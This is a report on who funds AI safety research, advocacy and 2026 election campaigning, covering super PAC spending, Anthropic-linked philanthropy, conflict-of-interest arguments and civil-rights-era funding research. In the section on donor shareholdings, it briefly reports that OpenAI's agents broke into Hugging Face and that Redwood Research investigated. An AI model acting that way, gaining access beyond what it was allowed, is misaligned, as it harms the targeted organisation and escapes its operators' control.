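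That is the strongest argument for an independent patron. The patron only has to commit the money before the results are in and leave the group alone until they arrive; it doesn't have to be wiser than Open Philanthropy. The Center for AI Policy had donors in 2024, but they decided again whether to fund it in 2025, when it had meetings and draft amendments to show but no law.

The three organisations also rely on overlapping donors for their independence from Open Philanthropy. Buterin has given to both FLI and MIRI. Tallinn sits on FLI's board, has been one of MIRI's largest donors and may support ControlAI. If Tallinn lost interest in campaigning, MIRI could operate on its reserves for about three years and FLI would be barely affected, but ControlAI might have to seek new funding immediately.

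## Election spending by AI safety donors in 2026

AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races in both parties by mid-October 2026, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). That is more than the $34 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its whole 2025 round, and more than twice what Williams, the former Center for AI Policy fellow, guessed that direct advocacy on AI safety receives in a year. Charities such as MIRI, which spent $350,309 on advertising in 2025, cannot tell voters whom to elect, so donors who want to fund that have to give without a tax deduction.

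### The threat that brought donors in

Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by AI investors and executives, launched in August 2025. It favors light regulation of AI and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Fortune (2025) reported that it hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown and spent $10 million against Katie Porter's Senate campaign in California. One of Leading the Future's two leaders was also a Fairshake spokesman.

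*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as building up a huge reserve, punishing candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules and rewarding allies in both parties. The reserve can influence legislators even when it isn't spent. A legislator who has watched a colleague lose to millions of dollars of attack ads may quietly drop a bill, and campaign finance reports won't show why.

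Leading the Future's reserve was large, though smaller than its publicity implied. News reports put it at around $100 million at launch, but the group's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), lists $50.1 million in contributions by the end of 2025. Half came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and nearly all the rest from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The total had reached $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which compiles FEC records. A second $25 million from Brockman would have brought it to about $100 million, but he withdrew the planned gift, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

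Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that Leading the Future's early fundraising prompted him to donate. He had seen crypto money shape most candidates' positions in 2024 and did not want the same to happen with AI. Other donors gave her similar reasons. They cared less about party or any particular bill than about industry money silencing candidates on an unpopular technology.

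Open Philanthropy's staff said they were too unsure which policies would help to put much money into advocacy. A donor who gives so that legislators feel free to propose AI laws doesn't need to know which law is best.

### Public First and Guardrails Alliance

Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Its lead super PAC has a Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and a Republican one, Defending Our Values. A 501(c)(4) called Public First Action oversees all three and does not have to name its donors. The *Public First* page of Citation Needed's political money tracker lists Brad Carson as head of the Democratic arm. Before his election work, Carson, a former congressman, ran Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose inside-track lobbying Open Philanthropy had helped fund.

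Guardrails Alliance gets its money from tech workers and teachers' unions, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). It has a super PAC and a 501(c)(4), and it mostly spends against candidates. It wants to make accepting the AI industry's money so damaging that politicians refuse it.

### What the filings show

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First's lead committee on 4 May 2026. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists his gift alongside seven from other employees of AI companies. The table also shows the committee's earlier receipts.

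| Donor to Public First's lead committee, to 30 June 2026 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | $1,000,000 | 20% |
| Five other Anthropic employees | $2,154,900 | 44% |
| Public First Action | $1,000,000 | 20% |
| One University of California employee | $500,000 | 10% |
| One Google DeepMind employee | $250,000 | 5% |
| One OpenAI employee, and small donors | $5,550 | Under 1% |
| Total | $4,910,450 | |

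The timing of the June gifts suggests they were meant for a New York primary that month. Between 8 and 11 June, four Anthropic employees, including the alignment researcher Jan Leike, and one Google DeepMind employee gave the lead committee a total of $2.4 million. On 12 June, according to Transformer's tracker, the committee sent $2 million to its Democratic arm, which was backing one candidate in the primary more heavily than any other candidate. The committee then raised almost nothing from July to September.

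Anthropic itself gave Public First Action $40 million, Gage reports, on top of what its staff gave personally. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, but the restriction is probably weaker than it sounds. Suppose the nonprofit had planned to spend $10 million from other donors, half on public education and half on elections. If Anthropic pays for the education, the whole $10 million can go to elections. Anthropic's gift may even raise the amount that Public First Action can lawfully spend on elections. A 501(c)(4) cannot make elections its primary activity, so spending more on education allows it to spend more on elections.

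Guardrails Alliance's funding is harder to trace. Curi reports that it had raised $11.7 million by October, but that figure combines the super PAC, which has to list its donors, with the 501(c)(4), which keeps its donors private. Guardrails had reported $741,778 in receipts by the end of June, so most of the $11.7 million either arrived after June or went to the 501(c)(4).

No single filing contains the $48 million total. The nearest check is Gage's figure, drawn from Transformer's tracker, of $44.4 million spent by safety-minded super PACs and their allies by 6 November. This overlaps with the $48 million, which also covers individual donors, so the two should not be added together. The industry's super PACs had spent $27.9 million, so on this evidence the safety side outspent the industry by about 1.6 to 1.

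Some of the money came from OpenAI employees. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that the company's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to the New York candidate and groups backing him, while the super PAC of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was trying to defeat him. Anthropic's staff gave in line with their chief executive.

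### Who moved over from charitable giving

Eliosoff, the clearest case, is active in New York's effective altruism community, whose members try to give where their money does the most good, usually through charities. Curi also names a donor from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving funds. Redwood itself cannot spend money on politics, but its employees can, even from salaries that philanthropy helps to pay.

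The filings don't show whether these donors cut their charitable gifts to pay for political ones. But the donors gave up the tax deduction they would have received for charitable gifts, so they presumably thought elections were much more urgent than the next research grant.

Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the large AI safety funders, do not appear among the disclosed donors to Public First's lead committee, although Public First Action could have received money from people it does not name. US law bars most foreign citizens from donating to elections, which probably rules out Tallinn, an Estonian. It also bars charitable foundations such as Good Ventures. Election work therefore brought AI safety a new set of donors, who could give without persuading Coefficient Giving's staff or an SFF panel.

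### New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee usually wins. Leading the Future's network spent more than $8.1 million against him. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that an early ad attacked laws like his as a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

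By July the network had spent about $8 million opposing candidates nationwide, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, so practically all of that spending was against Bores.

Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Citation Needed puts the figure at $13.2 million. Adding the other network's $8.1 million gives the $21.3 million that Sledge reports for the two networks together, 42% of their total spending on primaries.

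In the spring, Public First Action released a poll that put Bores at 20%, one point ahead of his rival Micah Lasher. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reports that the industry had by then outspent his supporters by more than three to one. The safety side later outspent the industry by a wide margin, but Bores lost to Lasher in June.

The result is awkward for both networks. Public First lost its most expensive race, and any legislator considering a safety bill saw that it could draw heavy spending against them. Leading the Future spent $8 million, but the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports Bores's view that the money drew more attention to AI as a political issue, though as the losing candidate he has reason to think so.

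### Florida, Montana and South Carolina

In Florida's 25th District, super PACs on the safety side spent $764,854 supporting the Republican Scott Singer and $715,675 attacking Daniel Franzese, his rival for the nomination, according to Transformer's Florida page. Citation Needed puts the total at about $1.6 million and attributes the spending to Defending Our Values. Singer won the nomination but lost in November to the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, one of the few candidates Leading the Future backed successfully in a competitive race.

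Guardrails Alliance did better in Montana's 1st District, where it campaigned against Aaron Flint. He lost, although Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $590,428 supporting him. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) had reported in October that the group would target members of both parties in competitive districts.

The AI industry's largest general-election spending was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Safety donors' money does not seem to have been important in that race. Andrews herself turned the industry's support for Graham into an attack line, which Guardrails wants every candidate to be able to do.

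### Nobody has measured the effect

No published study seems to have estimated how many votes this spending changed, and win rates are a poor substitute. Gage reports that Guardrails and an allied group, Tomorrow Together, campaigned against eleven candidates in the general election, all of whom lost. That count includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans, in an election where Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress. Gage warns that the effect of the spending is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

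Public First's record points more strongly to the wave. In notable races, four of the Democrats it backed won and four of the Republicans lost. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was an exception. The same network chose and funded both groups, so the results should not have split so neatly by party if its advertising had been decisive. Leading the Future's results also split by party. The three Republicans it backed in competitive races lost, and Moskowitz, a Democrat, won.

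In the exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of respondents rated AI and data centers as crucial to their choice of candidate or a major influence on it, and local voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in key races. Opposition to data centers differs from worry about losing control of AI, so safety donors may have helped elect people who feel strongly about electricity bills but have no settled view on whether anyone should build superintelligence.

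A better test would be how legislators behave, since fear of the industry was the reason for the spending. Some early signs suggest the threat shrank. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. The observers he interviewed thought the industry had realised how much the public disliked it. Safety money might have contributed by making attacks on candidates more expensive, but public anger alone would explain the retreat. Leading the Future still has enough money to frighten a House member, and it says it is already preparing for 2028.

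### Half campaign, half lobbying

Much of this spending, even on television ads, was not public campaigning in the usual sense of trying to change what people think about an issue. The Texas Tribune (2026) found AI super PACs running ads in Texas that did not mention AI. Such ads cannot persuade anyone about AI policy, but they help a candidate win, and the candidate knows who paid for them. The sponsor hopes for a sympathetic hearing later, which inside-track groups try to earn with briefings and expert advice.

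Guardrails is closer to public campaigning, because its attack works only if voters learn that a candidate took AI money and object to it. Protest and grassroots organisations do the same thing at almost no cost to donors, by asking politicians to pledge to refuse Leading the Future's support. More than 50 groups, including the Sunrise Movement and Indivisible, have joined *Bleeding the Future*, a pledge campaign by QuitGPT, which organises a ChatGPT boycott. Signatories include Senator Ed Markey and Representative Greg Casar, but politicians who never expected the money lose little by signing.

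### Objections to the spending

Many people in AI safety fear that it will become one party's cause, and Guardrails does little to ease that fear. Its director, Shaunna Thomas, told Curi that Republican leaders disagreed with most Americans on AI and that Democrats should boldly fill that gap. Public First and Eliosoff respond to the worry by giving to both parties. By Citation Needed's count, Public First spent $15.6 million for Democrats and $6.5 million for Republicans, but $13.2 million of the Democratic total was for Bores. The remaining $2.4 million is less than half of what it spent for Republicans.

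Most of those Republicans lost. Leading the Future told Curi that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition. The group has an interest in slowing its opponents down, but it is right about the 60 votes, and President Trump can veto any bill a Democratic Congress passes. Safety donors still need Republican allies and gained few in the election.

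Some Democrats object that Guardrails attacks people who could be useful. It targeted Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, whom a committee that supports Hispanic Democrats defended as a fighter for AI safeguards. Gomez lost. Critics also warned that opposing Democrats could elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate. Thomas replied that the election would test whether candidates who take the industry's money and oppose real regulation lose, and whether people understand why. By that reasoning, Guardrails can't make exceptions for Democrats who support safeguards, because others would learn that they can safely take the money. But a legislator who supports safeguards may then lose office permanently for accepting the wrong donation.

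Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its business. The question is fair, since Anthropic's staff supplied 64% of the lead committee's money. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also gave, which counts against a purely commercial explanation because they would be helping a competitor, but their gifts came to only about 5% of the same total. The RAISE Act also binds Anthropic, but a company that already publishes its safeguards would spend less to comply with such a law than a rival that does not. Sincere belief in regulation and commercial interest could therefore both lead donors to support it, and their stated motives aren't enough to tell the two apart. Public First's support for a rule that cost Anthropic more than its competitors would be better evidence.

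Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises the safety side for using groups that hide their donors. It also reports a watchdog's concern that DREAM NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores, was close enough to his campaign to raise the possibility of illegal coordination. On the industry side, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and another watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. Super PACs had until 3 December to report their finances for the last weeks of the race. Public First Action and the nonprofit half of Guardrails never have to name their donors.

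## Newer donors: AI company fortunes and general foundations

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its staff had supplied most of the disclosed money for Public First's lead committee in the election sixteen days earlier. The company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014.

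Donors have spent very little of the new money so far. The table separates what the main new sources had given from what they had promised and what observers expected.

| Source | Already given | Promised | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | No public total | 80% of their shares, $112 billion at the listing price | n/a |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | None announced | 5% of Anthropic's shares, $75 billion at the listing price | A further 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value |
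| OpenAI Foundation | About $130 million by mid-2026 | $1 billion in 2026 for all causes | About $250 million of that for AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $177 million in the first half of 2026 | n/a | About $350 million in 2026 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million in 2025 | $100 million in 2026 | n/a |
| All new AI wealth | n/a | n/a | $37 billion to $40 billion a year |

The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and the money can go to any cause. When Fortune (2026) reported the pledges in January, Dario Amodei cited the danger of extreme wealth concentration, which has no particular connection to AI safety. David Callahan, founder of the news site Inside Philanthropy, expects Anthropic's people to keep their word eventually. But he says in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that the very rich tend to give modestly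 at first, because they are busy and the choices are hard.

The Public Benefit Fund still needed stockholders' approval when Anthropic announced it in October. Journalists valued the 5% stake in the company very differently. Pillai (2026), in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, used the company's previous valuation and got $48 billion. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, assumed the company was worth $2 trillion and got $100 billion.

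EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reports that the fund and the commitments of founders and employees would together cover roughly 20% of the company. At the listing price that is $300 billion, which leaves

$300 billion − $75 billion − $112 billion = $113 billion

for employees and any shares the company adds to their gifts. The 20% is a rounded figure, so this could be off by $15 billion or more, but employees may end up directing about as much as the founders.

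The yearly projections are even less certain. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that AI wealth would create $370 billion in new charitable assets and $37 billion a year in giving. That assumes donors pay out 10% of assets a year, twice the 5% that US law generally requires of private foundations. Donor-advised funds have no minimum. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, estimated annual giving at about $40 billion, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Both estimates assumed that OpenAI would also list its shares.

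Much of this money will probably go to causes such as global health. Still, PauseAI's most ambitious budget, about $3.5 million a year, is less than 0.01% of Ransohoff's $37 billion.

### Employees get a match for charities

Most of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. What they do then will depend partly on a matching programme. The company offered early hires a match of three shares for each one they donated, and Olson reports that about half of all employees take part in some form of matching.

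The match appears to cover charities but not political gifts. If so, an early hire's gift of $100,000 in shares provides $400,000 to a charity such as MIRI or a think tank, but only $100,000 to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group. Before any tax deduction, the lobbying group would have to do more than four times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. One Anthropic employee who had pledged half their shares to charities later wondered whether this had been a mistake, because political giving might be worth more than the match and the tax savings.

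Anthropic also works with Daffy, which provides donor-advised funds. Sponsors of these funds often refuse to make grants to lobbying groups, so employees who put their shares into one mostly give up the option of funding such groups with that money, but they can still support charities that campaign in public.

The Public Benefit Fund has more legal freedom because Anthropic set it up as a wholly owned limited liability company, which lets it switch between kinds of giving. But Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. It gives as examples large gifts to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people, perhaps workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic will keep its own safety research inside the company.

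Anthropic has used company money for politics. When it gave $20 million to Public First Action, it complained that few organised efforts existed to mobilise people who understood the stakes. It described a later gift as a way to "raise the salience" of AI policy. Campaigners make a similar case for public campaigning, but Anthropic wants safeguards along with continued American leadership in AI, whereas PauseAI wants development to stop.

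### The OpenAI Foundation, Longview and Macroscopic

The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board and owns about 26% of the company. Olson values the stake at $130 billion, but it would be worth about $220 billion at OpenAI's $850 billion valuation from earlier in 2026. The foundation plans to give $1 billion in 2026, less than 1% of either figure.

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's AI resilience programme, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The programme is mostly about helping society withstand AI, and its stated priorities include neither lobbying nor public campaigns. Because the foundation's wealth comes from a single AI company, it has an obvious reason not to fund a campaign to close that company's laboratories.

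Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018 by the barrister Natalie Cargill, mainly designs giving plans and recommends grants for rich donors. It also runs its own funds, including one for frontier AI. Its Emerging Challenges Fund selects projects whose benefits are easy to explain and that appeal to a wide range of donors, criteria that disfavor politically divisive work. But Longview has also funded the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, so some of its money supports work aimed at readers outside government.

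Macroscopic Ventures, which started in 2019, puts its AI money into preventing misuse, the welfare of AI systems, and cooperation between advanced AIs. Policy groups' work could count as preventing misuse, but Macroscopic was among the funders that gave the Center for AI Policy nothing in 2025.

These organisations could soon be advising many more donors than they have staff for. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious evaluation of AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three investigators in late 2025 and handled about $140 million that year, or $47 million each. If a tenth of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, then at the same pace it would take

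$3.7 billion ÷ $47 million = 79

investigators. An overstretched evaluator will find it easier to enlarge a grant to a research group they already know than to investigate ten local chapters asking for $25,000 each.

Donors who can't find good advice may leave their money in donor-advised funds indefinitely. Groups could also hire too early, counting on money that donors have only promised. In 2022 a fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX sharply increased the money available for AI safety, then collapsed within months, and some recipients had to return their grants. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, argues that gifts of Anthropic shares are much safer, because employees earned the shares legitimately and nobody could claw the money back. A fall in the share price could still shrink future gifts.

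### General foundations

Some older foundations have joined for other reasons. In October 2025, ten of them, led by the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, a quarter of what Coefficient Giving publicly granted for AI safety in 2025.

Humanity AI focuses on democracy, education, culture, work and security. Its founders want ordinary people to have more say in how AI develops, and extinction is not their main worry. Their funding is a better fit for groups that organise around jobs or children's safety than for MIRI. Most of its members are private foundations, which can support organisers' general costs but not their lobbying.

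### The argument that Anthropic's investors won't fund a halt

Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The reasoning is that the large donors own Anthropic shares and avoid anything that threatens their wealth, so groups trying to halt AI development will go without money.

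The claim about ownership is mostly right. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, in May 2021, and sits on its board as an observer, according to the Substack essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Anthropic's announcement of that round also named Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which is now Macroscopic Ventures. So four of the seven funders in the table near the start of this report had a backer among Anthropic's first investors. A fifth, Lightcone Commons, gets much of its money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, and a sixth, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large share of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Some investors may have sold shares since.

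It is less clear that Good Ventures itself owns any. A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Cari Tuna told The New York Times that they had moved their stake to avoid profiting personally, but did not name the nonprofit that now holds it. The stake's growth can no longer make them richer, but it may increase how much they can give away. If the stake's reported value of $500 million reflected Anthropic's valuation of $183 billion in late 2025, the same shares would now be worth

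$500 million × (1,500 ÷ 183) = $4.1 billion,

less whatever later share issues took off. That is about four times what Coefficient Giving's staff expected Good Ventures to spend on AI safety in 2026.

Vitalik Buterin, the cryptocurrency donor behind the Future of Life Institute, is the main exception among the large donors.

### Do donors protect their shares?

Giving shares to charity weakens the motive to protect their value but doesn't remove it. A donor who plans to buy malaria nets with Anthropic shares still has a reason to want the price to rise, because a higher price would buy more nets. The Anthropic employee who had second thoughts about their pledge accepted that having charitable money dependent on the company's success was still a source of bias.

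Tallinn's behaviour doesn't fit the theory well. His 2026 priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, committees that could veto new systems, and off-switches, all of which could cost Anthropic a great deal. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices and has issued three downgrades. The essay that reports this still objects to the arrangement because an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its methods, SaferAI has published no conflict-of-interest policy, and a medical institute in the same position would have to disclose its ties even if its findings were harsh.

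Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which published Elmore's accusation and a long list of Anthropic's ties to the people who may receive its money. The list includes Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Berger has said of the AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

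OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving supports, to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Stan cites this as an example of the scrutiny that charitable money pays for. Coefficient Giving's support is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, though, because a donor with Anthropic shares loses nothing when an investigator embarrasses OpenAI.

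A better test is whether such donors refuse to fund work that would hurt Anthropic but fund work that would not. The work Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024 doesn't fit this pattern, because it had little to do with Anthropic's share price. Moskovitz's dislike of controversy explains those decisions and would equally explain a refusal to fund protest.

The theory also needs to distinguish regulation from a halt to AI development. Anthropic can tolerate safety rules, and might even gain from them, but a permanent halt would destroy much of its value. Shareholders acting in their own interest would therefore fund moderate advocacy but not groups that want development to stop.

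### Who has paid for groups that want a halt

The table compares money from known early Anthropic investors with money from other sources for three groups that want governments to stop the most advanced AI development.

| Group | From Moskovitz or Tallinn | From others |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2025 and early 2026 | $11.6 million | $4.7 million |
| PauseAI US, since 2024 | Early grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $200,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $100,000 through Manifund, and other gifts |
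| ControlAI | Possibly Tallinn | Unknown |

Two early investors in Anthropic gave MIRI more than twice as much as everyone else did in the same period, and most of it came from Moskovitz. Groups seeking a halt will not always go unfunded.

Moskovitz made his gift after the couple had moved their Anthropic shares to the nonprofit. That timing would fit a theory that personal profit had held him back, but the success of MIRI's book is a simpler explanation.

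Coefficient Giving's published grants include nothing for PauseAI, and no one with Anthropic shares has given protest groups the much larger sums they would need. This fits a conflict of interest, but it fits equally well with the reasons Coefficient Giving's staff have given, such as doubts about activists' claims and fear of alienating experts. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has no known Anthropic stake, also turned down the Center for AI Policy.

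Anthropic's employees will be a new group of donors, and their motives will be harder to judge. Transformer expects them to give little to PauseAI and MIRI and more to research, safety evaluations and practical rules that make the company look responsible. That prediction does not assume that employees are greedy. People who think nobody should build more powerful AI are unlikely to work at Anthropic, so most employees probably believe it is better to build it carefully. Their beliefs and their financial interest as shareholders would favor the same grants, so a list of those grants could not show which had mattered more. The first useful evidence will come after spring 2027, when employees can give freely.

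### Recipients can refuse too

Some organisations turn down AI industry money to protect their reputations. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with on major risk decisions. Tarbell refuses gifts from the leading AI companies and does not currently accept gifts from their employees. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. MIRI and the Center for AI Safety have not published a policy on gifts from those companies' staff.

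Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy has recommended that companies have outside bodies review their safety claims, and it requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Each large gift from an employee could therefore disqualify a possible reviewer, or at least give critics grounds to doubt its review.

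Even unbiased funders would have less to give if the AI companies' shares crashed. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming a "derivative" of the companies' valuations. Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, wants the field to diversify its funding and methods before newly rich AI employees start paying for policy work. Donors outside AI have begun to join, but mostly to fund other causes. In an interview published by Stanford PACS, Tuna said Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, twice the figure for 2024.

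### The charge that donors manufacture fear

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made nearly the opposite complaint in November 2025. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" that effective altruist billionaires had paid for. His evidence included a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Sacks is a venture capitalist who favours light regulation, so he too had an interest in the argument.

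He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI and existential risk, including university laboratories, blogs and campaign groups. She traces most of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and concludes that the movement was built from the top down. Her 2025 total of more than $1 billion covered efforts to study the risk and to reduce it.

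By October 2026 Weiss-Blatt's total had risen to $2.879 billion. If she kept the same definition, it again combines technical research with policy work and public persuasion. Coefficient Giving committed $871 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024, 2025 and August 2026, which alone would be 30% of the total. That money paid mostly for researchers, so her total cannot be read as a budget for frightening the public.

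The campaigns themselves cost far less. Adding the 2025 outreach spending of the Future of Life Institute and MIRI to rough yearly figures for ControlAI and the PauseAI groups gives

$5.8 million + $3.8 million + $3.3 million + $0.5 million = $13.4 million,

or under 2% of the $800 million a year that Tristan Williams, the former Center for AI Policy fellow, estimated for all AI safety work. Even if every dollar of the Future of Life Institute's $26.7 million in grants had gone to campaigning, the share would be about 5%.

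A conservative group, the Bull Moose Project, produced a bigger number. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the New York Post's account of it: a network centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and had pledges of $37.8 billion more. The second figure is exactly what Transformer had calculated for the Anthropic founders' pledges when the company was worth $380 billion:

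7 founders × $5.4 billion = $37.8 billion.

The report therefore appears to count money promised to any charity, including those that provide malaria nets, as money for alarm about AI. In its own breakdown, only $611 million of the $5.9 billion, about 10%, goes to political candidates, nonprofits that hide their donors, and AI safety organisations. Pixel Envy, a technology blog, calls the presentation deceptive.

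The charge has some basis, because donors do pay to spread warnings about AI. This Week in Startups' *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarises a Washington Post investigation which found that ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation worked with influencers to warn that superintelligence could threaten humanity. Viewers can reasonably want to know who paid for a video.

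But if these campaigns had created the public's fear, people would probably fear superintelligence most. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. The poll that ranked existential risk last among the public's worries about AI supports this, as do the local votes against data centers in November 2026. Sacks's comparison with China proves little, because the two countries differ in press freedom, politics and much else besides donors. Measuring the campaigns' effect would require polling from before and after them, or from similar places with and without them.

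Open Philanthropy replied to Sacks that it believed technology had greatly improved human life and that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks. Adelstein answered more bluntly that even AI developers think there is some chance of extinction, so rich people's agreement is no reason to dismiss the risk.

The accusation can still hurt the groups that take the money. In September 2026 the Trump White House attacked effective altruism while criticizing Anthropic. After the Public Benefit Fund's launch, a former White House official circulated a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei compared how bad it is for an adult to die with how bad it is for an infant to die. A conservative think tank that accepts Anthropic money could face such attacks in Republican offices, and a protest group that accepts it could lose members who see Anthropic as the problem.

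## What research on social movements says about funders and tactics

Nirit Weiss-Blatt's charge that rich donors built the AI safety movement from the top down resembles an old argument in sociology. In the 1970s John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that paid organisers and outside money drove much of the activism of the 1960s, which earlier writers had attributed to mass anger. Scholars then tested the idea on the American civil rights movement, using records of who gave money to whom. A donor choosing between a think tank and a protest group can learn from that work and from newer experiments on protest and AI, though few of the studies can establish cause and effect.

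### Did radicals bring in money for moderates?

Herbert Haines collected data on the outside income of seven civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970. He ranked them from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), the most radical. The moderates' income rose from 1957 onwards, as the radicals became prominent, and the whole movement's income grew dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965 donors gave less to SNCC and to the Congress of Racial Equality, another radical group. Haines concluded that white donors supported moderates because they disliked the radicals. He called the influence of radicals on moderates, whether helpful or harmful, the radical flank effect.

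Haines's data were poor. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, points out that 46% of the income figures were estimated or missing. Haines also left out the income of the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, although he thought fear of them had helped the moderates.

Complete accounts would not have settled the cause either, because donors may have been responding to the movement's victories or to national politics, both of which changed in the same years. Recent AI funding shows how easily two trends that rise together can mislead about cause. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety rose while protest groups were growing, but its staff attribute the increase to the speed of AI progress and do not mention protesters.

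According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared newspaper reports of protests with funding records and found that outside money followed protest. The money went mainly to moderate organisations and declined after 1973, when disruption had died down. Jenkins and Eckert thought it had "channeled" the movement in a moderate direction, but some grants went to known militants, apparently to support them. Jenkins and Halcli later studied the years 1953 to 1990 and concluded that foundation giving was "overwhelmingly reactive" to protest, as quoted in *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*.

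The order of events is good evidence that foundations did not start the civil rights protests, but it cannot show what the movement would have done without their money.

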